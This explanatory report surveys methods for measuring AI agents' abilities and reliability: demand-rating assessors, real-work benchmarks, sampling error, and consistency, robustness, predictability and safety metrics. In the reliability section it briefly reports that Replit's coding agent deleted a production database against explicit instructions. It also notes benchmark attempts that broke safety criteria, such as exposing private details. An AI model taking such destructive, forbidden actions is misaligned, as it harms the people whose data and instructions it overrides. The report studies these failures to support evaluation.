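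A model with an ability of 4.3 fails half the time at demand level 4.3, so it is not reliable up to that level. A user who needs 95% success must find the lower demand level where the model's curve reaches 95%. Weak models may have no such level, because their curves are well below 100% even at zero demand.

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. The reasoning models stood out in logic, mathematics and identifying relevant information. More surprisingly, they also stood out in understanding people's minds, though only about 300 questions tested this. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest.

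### Predicting success question by question

An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether a given system will succeed on a given instance, without running the system. Zhou and colleagues trained one for each of the 15 models, using that model's past successes and failures. Each assessor takes a question's 19 ratings and returns a probability of success. The assessors are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

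They compared it with two assessors that had no access to the ratings. One was also a random forest, but it received an average of numerical codes for the words in the question. The other was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned on the full text of the questions. Fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while training the assessor that used the ratings took about four seconds on a laptop chip.

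The first test used new questions from familiar tasks. For the other two, the researchers withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training, so the assessors had to predict success out of distribution. The table shows the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates across ten bands of predictions. The averages give more weight to models with higher scores.

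| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word averages | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Withheld tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Withheld benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings separated successes from failures as well as the fine-tuned model did, with an AUROC of 0.84, and their calibration error was 0.01. On unfamiliar material, they had a higher AUROC than the fine-tuned model. Their AUROC was 0.81 on withheld tasks, with a calibration error of 0.02, and 0.75 on withheld benchmarks, still far above the 0.5 of a forecast based only on the benchmark average.

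The averages hide that the ratings predicted individual successes less well for o1, the strongest model in the study, than for GPT-4o. This difference matters for today's systems. On withheld benchmarks, the ratings achieved an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o, against 0.74 for the fine-tuned assessor, but for o1 the two were almost level, at 0.710 and 0.704. The ratings were still clearly better calibrated for o1, with an error of 0.015 against 0.095. A user could therefore have estimated well how many answers o1 would get right on a new benchmark, but could have predicted much less accurately which ones.

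Zhou and colleagues blame the decline on gaps in the data. Some benchmarks combine demands in ways the others don't, so withholding one of them from training leaves the assessor with no similar examples to learn from. The data also include too few questions that the best models fail. Zhou and colleagues expect predictions for new benchmarks to become as good as those for familiar ones once the training questions adequately cover the range of demands and their combinations. This is plausible, but they have not yet tested it.

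Good predictions may not need all 18 scales. In the supplement to the Nature article, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors on only six of the 19 ratings, and the AUROC typically fell by 0.01 to 0.03, though it rose from 0.710 to 0.737 for o1 on withheld benchmarks. An assessor using only atypicality, volume and unguessability also predicted fairly well, which suggests that much of the variation in these test results has little to do with the abilities in the profile. The assessors never use the ability profiles. Their success is evidence that the demand ratings are informative, but it does not show that the 18 abilities are the right ones.

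### How several abilities combine

A profile predicts success only with a rule for combining abilities. If a system has plenty of one ability and too little of another, it may or may not be able to make up for the shortage. Prunty and colleagues made this choice explicit in August 2026, using a type of statistical model called a measurement layout. For each ability k, they calculate a margin,

m_k = c_k − λD_k,

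where c_k is the system's ability, D_k is the demand level, and λ sets how much one level counts. They set λ to 1. If a question doesn't need the ability at all, the margin is zero and has no effect. They pool the remaining margins into one number and convert it into a probability of success with σ, the S-shaped function from item response theory:

P = σ(α + pooled margin).

The intercept α raises or lowers the probability of success on every question.

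Suppose a system has levels of 4 and 2 on two abilities, a question demands levels of 1 and 3, and α is zero. The margins are 3 and −1. If the abilities can compensate for each other, as people can often make up for a poor memory by taking notes, the pooled margin is the average, which is 1, and the system has a 73% chance of success. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, as in driving, where excellent spatial reasoning alone is not enough, the pooled margin is −1 and the chance is 27%.

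Prunty and colleagues use a formula called a soft minimum that covers both cases and everything in between:

pooled margin = −(1/τ) · log[ (1/K) · Σ e^(−τ·m_k) ],

where K is the number of abilities that the question needs. The exponential gives the worst margins the most weight, and τ controls how much. As τ approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as τ grows, the result approaches the smallest margin. With τ = 1, the example gives a pooled margin of about −0.33 and a 42% chance of success.

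The researchers chose τ = 1 after simulating the answers of 20 invented systems with known abilities and checking how well the method recovered those abilities. The lowest correlation between true and estimated values for any ability was 0.61 with plain averaging and 0.76 with τ = 1. But they generated the answers with the same rule that they used to analyse them. They therefore found a convenient rule for estimating abilities, but leave open whether success on real tasks follows it. The system in the example has a 27% or a 73% chance of success, depending on whether it does.

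### Matching AI systems to office and factory work

Prunty and colleagues wanted to help organisations decide which tasks to hand to AI, so they built a set of questions around abilities that most jobs need, such as memory, planning, language and social understanding. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both rated how much of each ability the questions demanded. The researchers dropped two of the 18 abilities because the two models' ratings did not agree. They combined the other 16 into eight groups, since many of the demands rose and fell together. The final set had 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks.

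They tested six systems: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini. All six had similarly shaped profiles. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, in reasoning about how to use objects, and in keeping track of objects that are out of sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average ability. Its biggest lead was in planning, where it reached 4.25 and the next best system reached 2.37.

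The researchers then asked workers what their jobs require. After checking for completeness and attention, they kept 410 of 539 questionnaires, from workers in six fields ranging from warehousing to programming. Each respondent chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as problem solving, checking and building rapport. For each of the five, they designed a "robot helper" by picking five abilities and dividing 100 points among them. Planning, language and several kinds of memory received the most points in nearly every activity. Respondents gave more weight to understanding people for social activities and to recognising patterns for analytical ones.

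A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities, weighted by these points. (This is a geometric mean on the original scale, before taking logarithms.) Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, with scores of 4.1 to 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash was consistently second. The other four systems had overlapping scores between 1.7 and 3.4. The order hardly changed between activities. The main exception was GPT-4o mini, which rose to third for building rapport.

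This result gives some support to using a single scale, because choosing by one overall number would have led to the same system for every activity. Prunty and colleagues explain that most activities require the same core abilities, so a system that is good at planning and control does best on nearly all of them. The activities are also defined very broadly. "Problem solving" covers the work of both warehouse managers and programmers, and averaging over the two may hide cases in which an ability profile would help.

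The method can be applied to a single organisation or duty. For one company, the researchers used 35 employees' answers to compare the importance of each activity with the six systems' average suitability for it. Communicating and researching looked like the best opportunities for AI. Problem solving and using computers were important, but the systems were less suitable for them.

### Weak points and the authors' replies

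The workplace score can be used to compare systems, but it is not a probability of success. The employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it a task demands. Suppose an activity gives 60% of its weight to the first ability in the earlier example and 40% to the second. The system with abilities of 4 and 2 scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, however hard the task is. If the task demands level 1 of both abilities, and success depends on the weaker ability, the system succeeds 73% of the time. If the task demands level 5 of the second ability, the system succeeds 5% of the time. An organisation could therefore use the score to choose which of two systems to try first, but not to judge whether either is good enough.

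Prunty and colleagues accept this and describe the score as a way to choose candidates for a pilot, as an aptitude test can shorten a list of applicants without replacing the probation period. As a remedy, they propose applying the demand rubrics to the work itself, as ADeLe does with test questions. They had not done so because few collections of real tasks exist to annotate, and employees could not rate every task by hand. Even then, they point out, the ratings would describe what a task demands of a person. A programmer relies on planning and practised skills, while an AI system may write the same code by recognising patterns, so the ratings would still need checking against results from use.

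A second weakness is that hard questions tend to be hard in several ways at once. In ADeLe, the demand for abstraction had correlations above 0.8 with the demands for logical reasoning and for an aspect of critical thinking. When demands rise together, it is hard to tell which ability a failing system lacks. Zhou and colleagues reply that the correlations come from the choice of benchmarks. They count two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would need a lot of one and little of the other, and they want future versions to include "purer" questions. This is a good defence of the list of scales, but it does not correct the estimates from the present questions. They acknowledge in their supplement that the dominant slices depend on how demands correlate in the collection. ADeLe's ability estimates therefore depend more on the choice of questions than the Llama example suggests.

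The collection also has very few good questions at level 5 or above. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the collection correctly, and models have improved greatly since. Some abilities in the published profiles are higher than 5, where there are no separate levels to test them against. To extend the curves that far, the researchers assume that success falls to zero at a hypothetical level 20 and give this point half of the total weight in the fit, so the highest ability estimates partly reflect this assumption. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the questions now at 5+ into levels 5 to 10 and leave the lower ratings unchanged.

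Levels also mean different things in the two projects. Zhou and colleagues treat level 4 as twice the demand of level 2. Prunty and colleagues multiply the difficulty by e, or about 2.7, at each level, so level 4 is more than seven times as difficult as level 2. They also make no claim about what share of people could meet each level. The choice doesn't affect which of two questions is harder on a single scale, but it matters for pooling, because a margin of 3 on one scale can offset a shortfall of 1 on another only if distances on the two scales are comparable.

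Neither project tested much of the work that people now give to agents. Zhou and colleagues used only text questions with answers that a model could grade automatically, and they excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones. Prunty and colleagues tested models without the harness they would have in practical use. They note that software that tracks what is happening in the background can, in effect, give a model the object permanence it lacks, and that well-described tools make it easier to see which actions are possible. Both groups say that others can add new scales and kinds of question to the same framework. Until someone does, a profile of a model tested without its harness may be a poor guide to an agent built on that model.

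Using a language model to rate questions for other language models may also seem circular. Prunty and colleagues answer that the annotating model only applies rubrics that people wrote, and that its ratings agree with those of experts. In ADeLe, however, GPT-4o rated the questions, helped to grade the answers and was one of the 15 models under test. The researchers also removed questions on which the graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answers. This may partly explain why GPT-4o was the most predictable model, though it was also the most predictable for the two assessors that did not use the ratings.

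Finally, a system can have every ability a task needs and still fail because of how it tends to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with ADeLe, gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system would choose the chance of $500 and a very cautious one would take the $10, even if both could do the arithmetic. In the usual formula more ability always helps, but here both too much and too little caution lead to failure.

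They therefore give each question a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ for a tendency θ, and multiply two S-shaped curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

The first curve rises as θ passes the lower limit, and the second falls as it passes the upper one. A scales the peak to 100%, and a sets how steep the sides are. If there is no upper limit, the formula reduces to the ordinary one for ability. The researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion and the habit of answering questions without knowing the answer. Tendencies measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and abilities and tendencies together predicted success better than either alone. To measure the tendencies, the researchers wrote questions easy enough that ability would hardly matter, so tendencies may have a smaller effect on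 ordinary work.

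## The view that systems should be tested on samples of real work

An employer who wants to know whether an AI system can do a job can give the system a few dozen real examples of the job and count how many it does well enough to use. The employer doesn't need an ability profile or a theory of which abilities the job needs and how they combine. The model's knowledge, tendencies and harness all affect the result, as they will in use. If the examples are a fair sample of the job, the share of passes is a direct estimate of p, averaged over that job.

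Tests that look alike can give very different results, which is a good reason to test on the work itself. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular set of command-line tasks. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the same agent 105 tasks based on professionals' past projects, which agents can also attempt from a command line, and it passed 23.3% of them.

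To build such a test, researchers have to decide what work to sample, choose examples, recreate the setting in which the work is done and grade the results. They can introduce bias at each step.

### Deciding what work to sample

A sampling frame is the list from which testers draw their sample. Some testers start from a list of occupations. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US economic output. The Remote Labor Index uses the job categories of Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led from the University of California, Berkeley, groups the occupations in the US government's classification into 55 fields by the kind of software work they involve, leaving out sectors whose core work is not digital. Its team found that GDPval covers 16 of these fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14.

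*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) recommends more tests of management and legal work, two highly digital fields that benchmarks have neglected. It also finds too much emphasis on getting information and working with computers, and too little on dealing with other people.

Other testers start from what people ask AI systems to do. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) began with 10,456,576 requests to personal assistants, from users who had agreed to share them for research. They used a computer to group similar requests and kept the 250 largest groups. The model GPT-6.1 Sol then read 100 requests from each group, classified 233 of the groups as coherent, and wrote a typical scenario for each of those. Developers built tasks from these scenarios, and the final benchmark has 100 tasks.

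A log of requests describes real demand better than a list of occupations, but it leaves out unusual requests and those that users have learned not to make. It also reflects only one product's customers. The Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克 describes a clear example in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*: RealReplicaBench, which comes from Alibaba's international trading site. Its makers reduced about 1.6 million conversations to 200,000 workflows, then to about 2,000 with high commercial value, and finally to 107 that they could reproduce and grade. The final sample is much narrower than what the customers asked for. The makers also sell an agent for this work, Accio Work. When the tested models ran in Accio's harness instead of an open one called Pi, the number that passed more than half the tasks rose from two to six.

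### Choosing the tasks

None of these benchmarks is a random sample from its frame. For Agents' Last Exam, experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. Reviewers rejected anything too small, such as applying a colour filter to a video, though such jobs may fill much of a video editor's day. ShellBench's developers invented the files and details of each task, and the score weights all tasks equally, however common each request is.

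Testers may also favour tasks of a certain difficulty. ShellBench's reviewers considered how hard each task was, using trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the models they later ranked. ShellBench's first author, Vincent Koc, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, that the team wanted tasks that "gave us good signals" about the models' performance. Tasks that every model passes don't show which model is best, but they may make up a large part of what users need. ShellBench's pass rates may therefore be lower than they would be on a random sample of the same requests.

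### Recreating the surroundings and grading the work

ShellBench puts each task in a cluttered workspace. Among the 90 tasks with a marking scheme, the median workspace has 188 files. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows that someone has booked the whole place for that evening. Agents' Last Exam gives the agent a virtual computer with the software professionals use, and keeps the reference answer in a folder the agent cannot open.

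| Benchmark | Work sampled | Tasks | Surroundings | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 occupations | 1,320, written by experts; about 200 are public | A request and any input files | Experts compare the output with a professional's, without knowing which is which |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance work on Upwork | About 250 past projects | The client's brief and files | Experts |
| Agents' Last Exam | 55 digital fields | 1,490, from experts' own projects | A virtual computer with specialist software | Code, with a language model for about 7% of workflows |
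| ShellBench | Requests to personal assistants | 100, built from common kinds of request | Emails, calendars, files and simulated apps | A language model with a marking scheme for 90 tasks, code for 10 |

Scores from GDPval and Agents' Last Exam measure different things. In GDPval, experts say which of two pieces of work they prefer, which gives a win rate. This is not a success rate, because an agent's report can beat a professional's poor one and still be unusable. Agents' Last Exam reports both a full-pass rate and an average score with partial credit. In many of its tasks, code first checks an essential condition, such as whether a cutting tool would hit the machine. Work that fails this check scores zero, and the code measures the quality of work that passes.

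An attempt at a ShellBench task passes only if it meets every criterion. The criteria include 381 for safety, such as not exposing private details. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they left out the names of the files that supported the choice, which the user had asked for. Someone who only wanted a restaurant would put the success rate at 98% instead of 26%.

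GPT-6.1 Sol, again one of the models under test, judged the attempts at the 90 tasks. People checked a sample of its decisions and agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. A single wrong fail makes an otherwise perfect attempt fail, so some models' scores may be too low. Koc and colleagues did not check the judge's verdicts on whole attempts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

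### Results by task, occupation and harness

*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced results in November for 12 models and 53,100 attempts. The December version covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%, averaged over five harnesses and three effort settings. The lowest figure was 18.8%, for GPT-6 Luna. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 66.4%.

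Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion. The criteria do not record how bad a failure would be, so a user who wants to set a limit on harm still has to read the criteria themselves. In one scheduling task, for example, 76% of attempts failed to make sure that someone would collect a child from school, and an agent could fail by not mentioning the pickup.

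In June 2026, the best combination on Agents' Last Exam, Codex with GPT-5.5, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest of three tiers and none in the hardest. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, now lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 38.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 34.2%. These percentages match 58 and 52 passes out of 152, the number of public tasks used in June, so they are probably comparable with the earlier result.

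Scores varied greatly by occupation. In June, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both averaged roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agricultural and environmental work, 50–55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. Scores on RealReplicaBench and two other Chinese benchmarks vary similarly by type of task, though the benchmarks' rules differ too much for a strict comparison. 数字生命卡兹克 reports that the best models passed 61% of online-trading tasks, 74% of tasks in three Tencent apps, and 32.5% of weeks-long personal projects, such as finding a flat. These results predate the current models.

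The models' ranking also changes with the type of work, as it did on the tax assignments in Surge AI's DAYJOB. The table shows those results alongside those from Agents' Last Exam and ShellBench at the highest effort setting.

| Model | ShellBench | Agents' Last Exam | Tax assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.3% | 34.2% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | – | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.9% | 38.2% | 9.2% |
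| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48.9% | – | 10.8% |

Of these models, the two that did worst at everyday errands did best at tax. The exact order is uncertain because the tax figures come from few assignments and the harnesses differ. Still, someone who chose a tax assistant by its ShellBench score would have had no good reason to think they had picked the best one.

A model's harness matters less than the model when the models differ widely. Within one ShellBench harness, the best and worst models were typically 47.9 points apart, while the best and worst harnesses for one model were 8.3 points apart. Among the five leading models, the gap between models was 7.9 points and the gap between harnesses was 9.6 points. Koc and colleagues picked these five by their scores, which partly explains why the models are so close. GPT-6.1 Sol's pass rate was 64.7% in the Hermes harness and 53.2% in Claude Code.

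Agents' Last Exam shows the same pattern, with a spread of 16.8 points between models and 5 to 7 points between harnesses. The harness can have a larger relative effect on hard tasks. On MBABench, a set of 101 financial-modelling tasks, Snorkel AI lists pass rates for Astra of 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

Some of these differences come from a poor fit between model and harness. Gemini 4 Carbon failed every criterion in about 13% of its attempts in both Pi and Claude Code, but in almost none of its attempts in Hermes or OpenClaw. Koc and colleagues take these total failures as a sign that the agent left no work to grade. A company that saw only Gemini's average of 58.7% could not tell that its choice of harness might prevent many of the failures.

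### How precise a sample of 100 tasks is

Suppose an agent passes 62.5% of 100 tasks, with one attempt at each, and the tasks are independent random draws from the job. The standard error is

√(0.625 × 0.375 / 100) ≈ 0.048,

and 1.96 standard errors give a 95% margin of about 9.5 percentage points. The agent's true success rate on the job could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 72%.

GPT-6 Astra made 4,500 attempts on ShellBench, 45 at each of 100 tasks. If these had been 4,500 different tasks, the margin of error would be 1.4 points. But judging by how consistent Astra was from one attempt to the next, even unlimited attempts at the same tasks would leave a margin of up to about 7.5 points. The error figures Koc and colleagues print beside each score are mostly below 3 points because they cover only the variation between attempts.

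Comparisons between models are a little easier, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If two models get different results on 30 of 100 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 1.96 × √(0.3 / 100), or 10.7 points. Testers would need about 9,500 tasks to confirm a gap of 1.1 points, the difference between first and third place on ShellBench.

Tasks that share material provide less information than independent ones. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, but they are spread across 33 simulated projects, and tasks in the same project use the same files. If results within a project correlated at only 0.1, the 480 tasks would provide about as much information as 204 independent ones.

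Users usually need an answer for one kind of task, which makes the problem worse. If 100 tasks cover ten kinds equally, a pass rate of 62.5% on one kind has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. One tier of Agents' Last Exam has 55 tasks for its 55 fields, so a single result can decide whether an agent appears able to work in a field. To be 95% sure of a success rate of at least 90%, a user would have to see the system complete 29 independent tasks of that kind without a failure, or 299 for a success rate of at least 99%.

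All of these figures assume random sampling. They do not account for the bias from choosing tasks for their difficulty, and they do not apply to kinds of task that the testers left out.

### Choosing tasks on a limited budget

Testing on large samples is expensive. One attempt at a task in Agents' Last Exam costs $3 to $10 on average with a leading agent, so a pass through the public set costs roughly $500 to $1,500. A company may want to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the harness.

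*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, November 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing which benchmark tasks to run, to find which best estimated an agent's score on the full benchmark and which found the most failures. None of the 14 methods used earlier results to choose tasks. The researchers used published results for 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks, so they could check any selection against the full score without running an agent.

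Category partition was the best method overall for estimating the score. It sorts tasks by features such as type, programming language and length, then takes one task from each category in turn until the budget runs out. With a fifth of the tasks, it had the lowest typical error on five of the ten benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, its median error was 1.8 points, against 3.3 for random selection. It cut the cost for one agent, GPT 5.2 Codex, from $225 to $47 with an error of 0.8 points. But on a set of programming-contest problems, its error was 13.8 points, against 4.2 for random selection. Random selection has no built-in bias, so it is the safer choice when nobody has checked the categories.

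A better way to find failures was to have a language model rate how hard each task looked and run the hardest first. On SWE-bench Verified, the best version of this method found 53 failures in 100 tasks, while random selection found about 27. But it estimated the full score poorly, with a median error of 25.8 points, and reweighting the results could not fix this because the easiest tasks had no chance of selection. The hard tasks also cost more to run, at $80 compared with $47 for category partition.

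Asgari and colleagues also tried choosing tasks that about half of the other agents had passed. Such tasks are good for ranking agents, but the scores estimated from them had a median error of 12.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. This supports the worry about ShellBench, since testers who choose tasks that separate models can get a misleading success rate.

The categories can help find a system's range as well as save money. Among repairs to the web framework Django whose descriptions included no error messages, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 9 of the 59 with the shortest descriptions and 7 of the 14 with the longest. A developer could use this to decide which repairs to check by hand, though 14 tasks are too few to set a firm limit.

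Even the best of these estimates approximates only the benchmark score, which may be a poor guide to success on a company's own repairs.

### Ageing, gradable tasks and unexplained failures

Work samples go out of date because models improve, developers may train on published tasks, and people start asking for different things. The usual remedy is to keep most tasks private and replace them over time. Agents' Last Exam has published only 150 of its 1,490 task instances and plans to rotate others in. Across groups of fields, pass rates on the public tasks correlated closely with those on the full set (0.89), but they were lower overall because the public set contains every task in the hardest tier. Rotation makes progress harder to track. Version 1.1 has 122 tasks, and a score on those would not be directly comparable with one from June.

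A more serious objection is that testers choose tasks because they can grade them. Agents' Last Exam excludes "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively, but it accepts reproducing an existing game because code can compare the copy with the original. Designing something new is arguably the more typical job. Developers can also train models more easily on work that code can check, so results on gradable tasks probably overstate how well agents do on other tasks.

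GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid part of this problem by paying experts to grade. Sun, Han and colleagues instead break some judgements into narrow questions for a language model, such as whether a 3D object has obvious seams. This lets them include some visual work, but someone still has to know in advance what a good result looks like.

Critics also object that a pass rate does not show why a system failed. *READY or Not* (2026) notes that tests of this kind mainly measure whether the work gets done and how well. That may be enough for a user who only assigns the sampled job, but a user with a slightly different job needs to know whether the agent failed because it lacked knowledge, planned badly or could not operate the software.

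Sun, Han and colleagues had language models read the records of failed attempts by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and sort them by cause. They attribute 47% of the failures to a bad approach (including 17% in which the agent stopped too early), 31% to poor understanding, and 22% to faulty execution. They conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of domain knowledge, but their category for gaps in domain knowledge contains only 25% of the failures, fewer than the 30% they attribute to a wrong strategy.

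Demand ratings, which Prunty and colleagues hoped to extend to real work, could explain an agent's failures more systematically. If each task in these benchmarks were rated, testers could check whether the agent fails more often on tasks that require a lot of planning or specialist knowledge.

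## The view that reliability needs its own measurements

Suppose two agents each pass 80% of a set of 100 tasks. The first always solves 80 of the tasks and always fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task. If both attempt each task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 80% of the tasks. The second does so on about 33%, because 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33.

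Two measures bring out the difference. If p_i is an agent's chance of success on task i, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k,

pass^k = the average over tasks of (p_i)^k.

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks, both are 80% whatever k is. For an agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%.

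Which agent is better depends on the work. A programmer with a good automatic test can rerun the second agent until its code passes. An airline's service desk gets one attempt per customer, and a wrong refund may be hard to reverse. The first agent would suit the airline better, provided the staff know which 20 kinds of request to handle themselves.

Average success hides this difference and others like it, according to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University published at the machine-learning conference ICML. They measure four properties separately, which they took from engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

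- Consistency: whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when the wording or the surroundings change.
- Predictability: whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do.

All four are relevant to the range of applicability. For example, robustness is about how the success probability p(x, c) changes with the conditions c, and safety is about the harm h(x, c).

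Rabanser and colleagues cite failures in real use. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to. New York City's business chatbot gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. The researchers conclude that their metrics could have exposed such weaknesses before release. This is plausible for the chatbot, since asking the same question ten times is easy, but less certain for the coding agent, because a test would have to give it an opportunity to delete a database.

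### The twelve metrics

Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Four of them measure consistency. For a single task, outcome consistency is

C = (2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent gets 1 for five successes out of five, and also for five failures. It gets 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Few attempts make agents look more consistent than they are, because attempts sometimes agree by luck. With five attempts per task, an agent whose results were coin flips would average 0.2 instead of 0.

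This formula corrects a mistake in the preprint's version, which gave 0 to every task on which the attempts did not all agree, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. Four readers spotted the mistake independently. Older figures, including the 30–75% range in the researchers' first announcement, are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

Two more metrics compare the actions an agent takes on different successful attempts at a task. One compares the mix of actions, such as the number of searches and file edits. The other compares their order by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Order can matter even when the result is right. If an agent sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock, an interruption between the two steps could leave the customer charged for an item that is out of stock.

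The last consistency metric measures how consistently an agent uses resources such as time and money. It equals e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of the standard deviation of resource use to its mean. If an agent's costs and times typically vary by a quarter of their average, it scores e^(−0.25), or about 0.78.

The three robustness metrics are ratios of success rates:

R = min(success rate after the change / normal success rate, 1).

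The ratio divides an agent's success rate after a change by its success rate before it. The changes are tool faults, a different format for data and tools, and reworded instructions. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% when instructions are reworded scores 0.75. The ratio compares only totals, so an agent that fails ten tasks it previously passed and passes ten it previously failed still scores 1.

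Predictability has three metrics, all based on the agent's own confidence. Two are familiar: calibration (1 minus the calibration error) and AUROC. The third is based on the Brier score:

P = 1 − the average of (c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that reports 90% confidence adds an error of 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

The two safety metrics are the share of tasks with no violation and the severity of the violations that do occur. A judge rates each violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and only the worst one in each task counts. Together they give

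safety = 1 − (violation rate × average severity).

GPT-5.5, for example, broke a rule in 6.4% of its customer-service tasks, with an average severity of 0.6. Its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. An agent that committed a violation of the highest severity in 4% of its tasks would get the same score, so a user with a strict limit on harm needs to see the violation rate and the severity separately.

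The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology* page defines overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, with predictability measured only by the Brier-based metric. The researchers leave safety out of the average so that good scores on the other measures can't hide rare but serious failures.

### How the researchers ran the tests

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning, and the agent's answer must match the reference exactly. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and talks to simulated customers, and it succeeds if it leaves the airline's database in the right state. The researchers used 26 τ-bench tasks that an earlier audit had found to be free of errors.

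The protocol calls for five runs of each task, but the published τ-bench success rates, such as 79.5% and 60.3%, are rounded multiples of 1/78, which suggests that the current figures come from three runs of the 26 tasks. Where a model allowed it, the temperature was set to zero, which turns off deliberate randomness in the choice of words. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding and load on the provider's servers.

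GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments common in ordinary typing. These were supposed to keep the same meaning. But in one of the paper's examples, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, while the new version is about Paris, which makes the task easier.

The researchers put a wrapper around the agent's tools that gave each call a 20% chance of triggering a timeout, server error or similar fault. In the published pseudocode, the wrapper itself then makes up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so the agent sees an error in only about 2% of its calls.

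Rabanser and colleagues changed formats by, for example, renaming data fields and writing "14:00" as "2:00 PM". After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. They then used GPT-4o to judge from the records whether the agent had broken any rules. They fixed the list of metrics before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice.

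### Slow gains over two years

Over 24 months of releases, success rates climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, success rates averaged over the two benchmarks range from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Some of this narrowness comes from the metrics themselves. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent, and it has few successes to lose when something changes. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 20.5%, an outcome consistency of 0.76 and a robustness of 0.98. A user who sets a minimum for overall reliability therefore also needs to set one for success.

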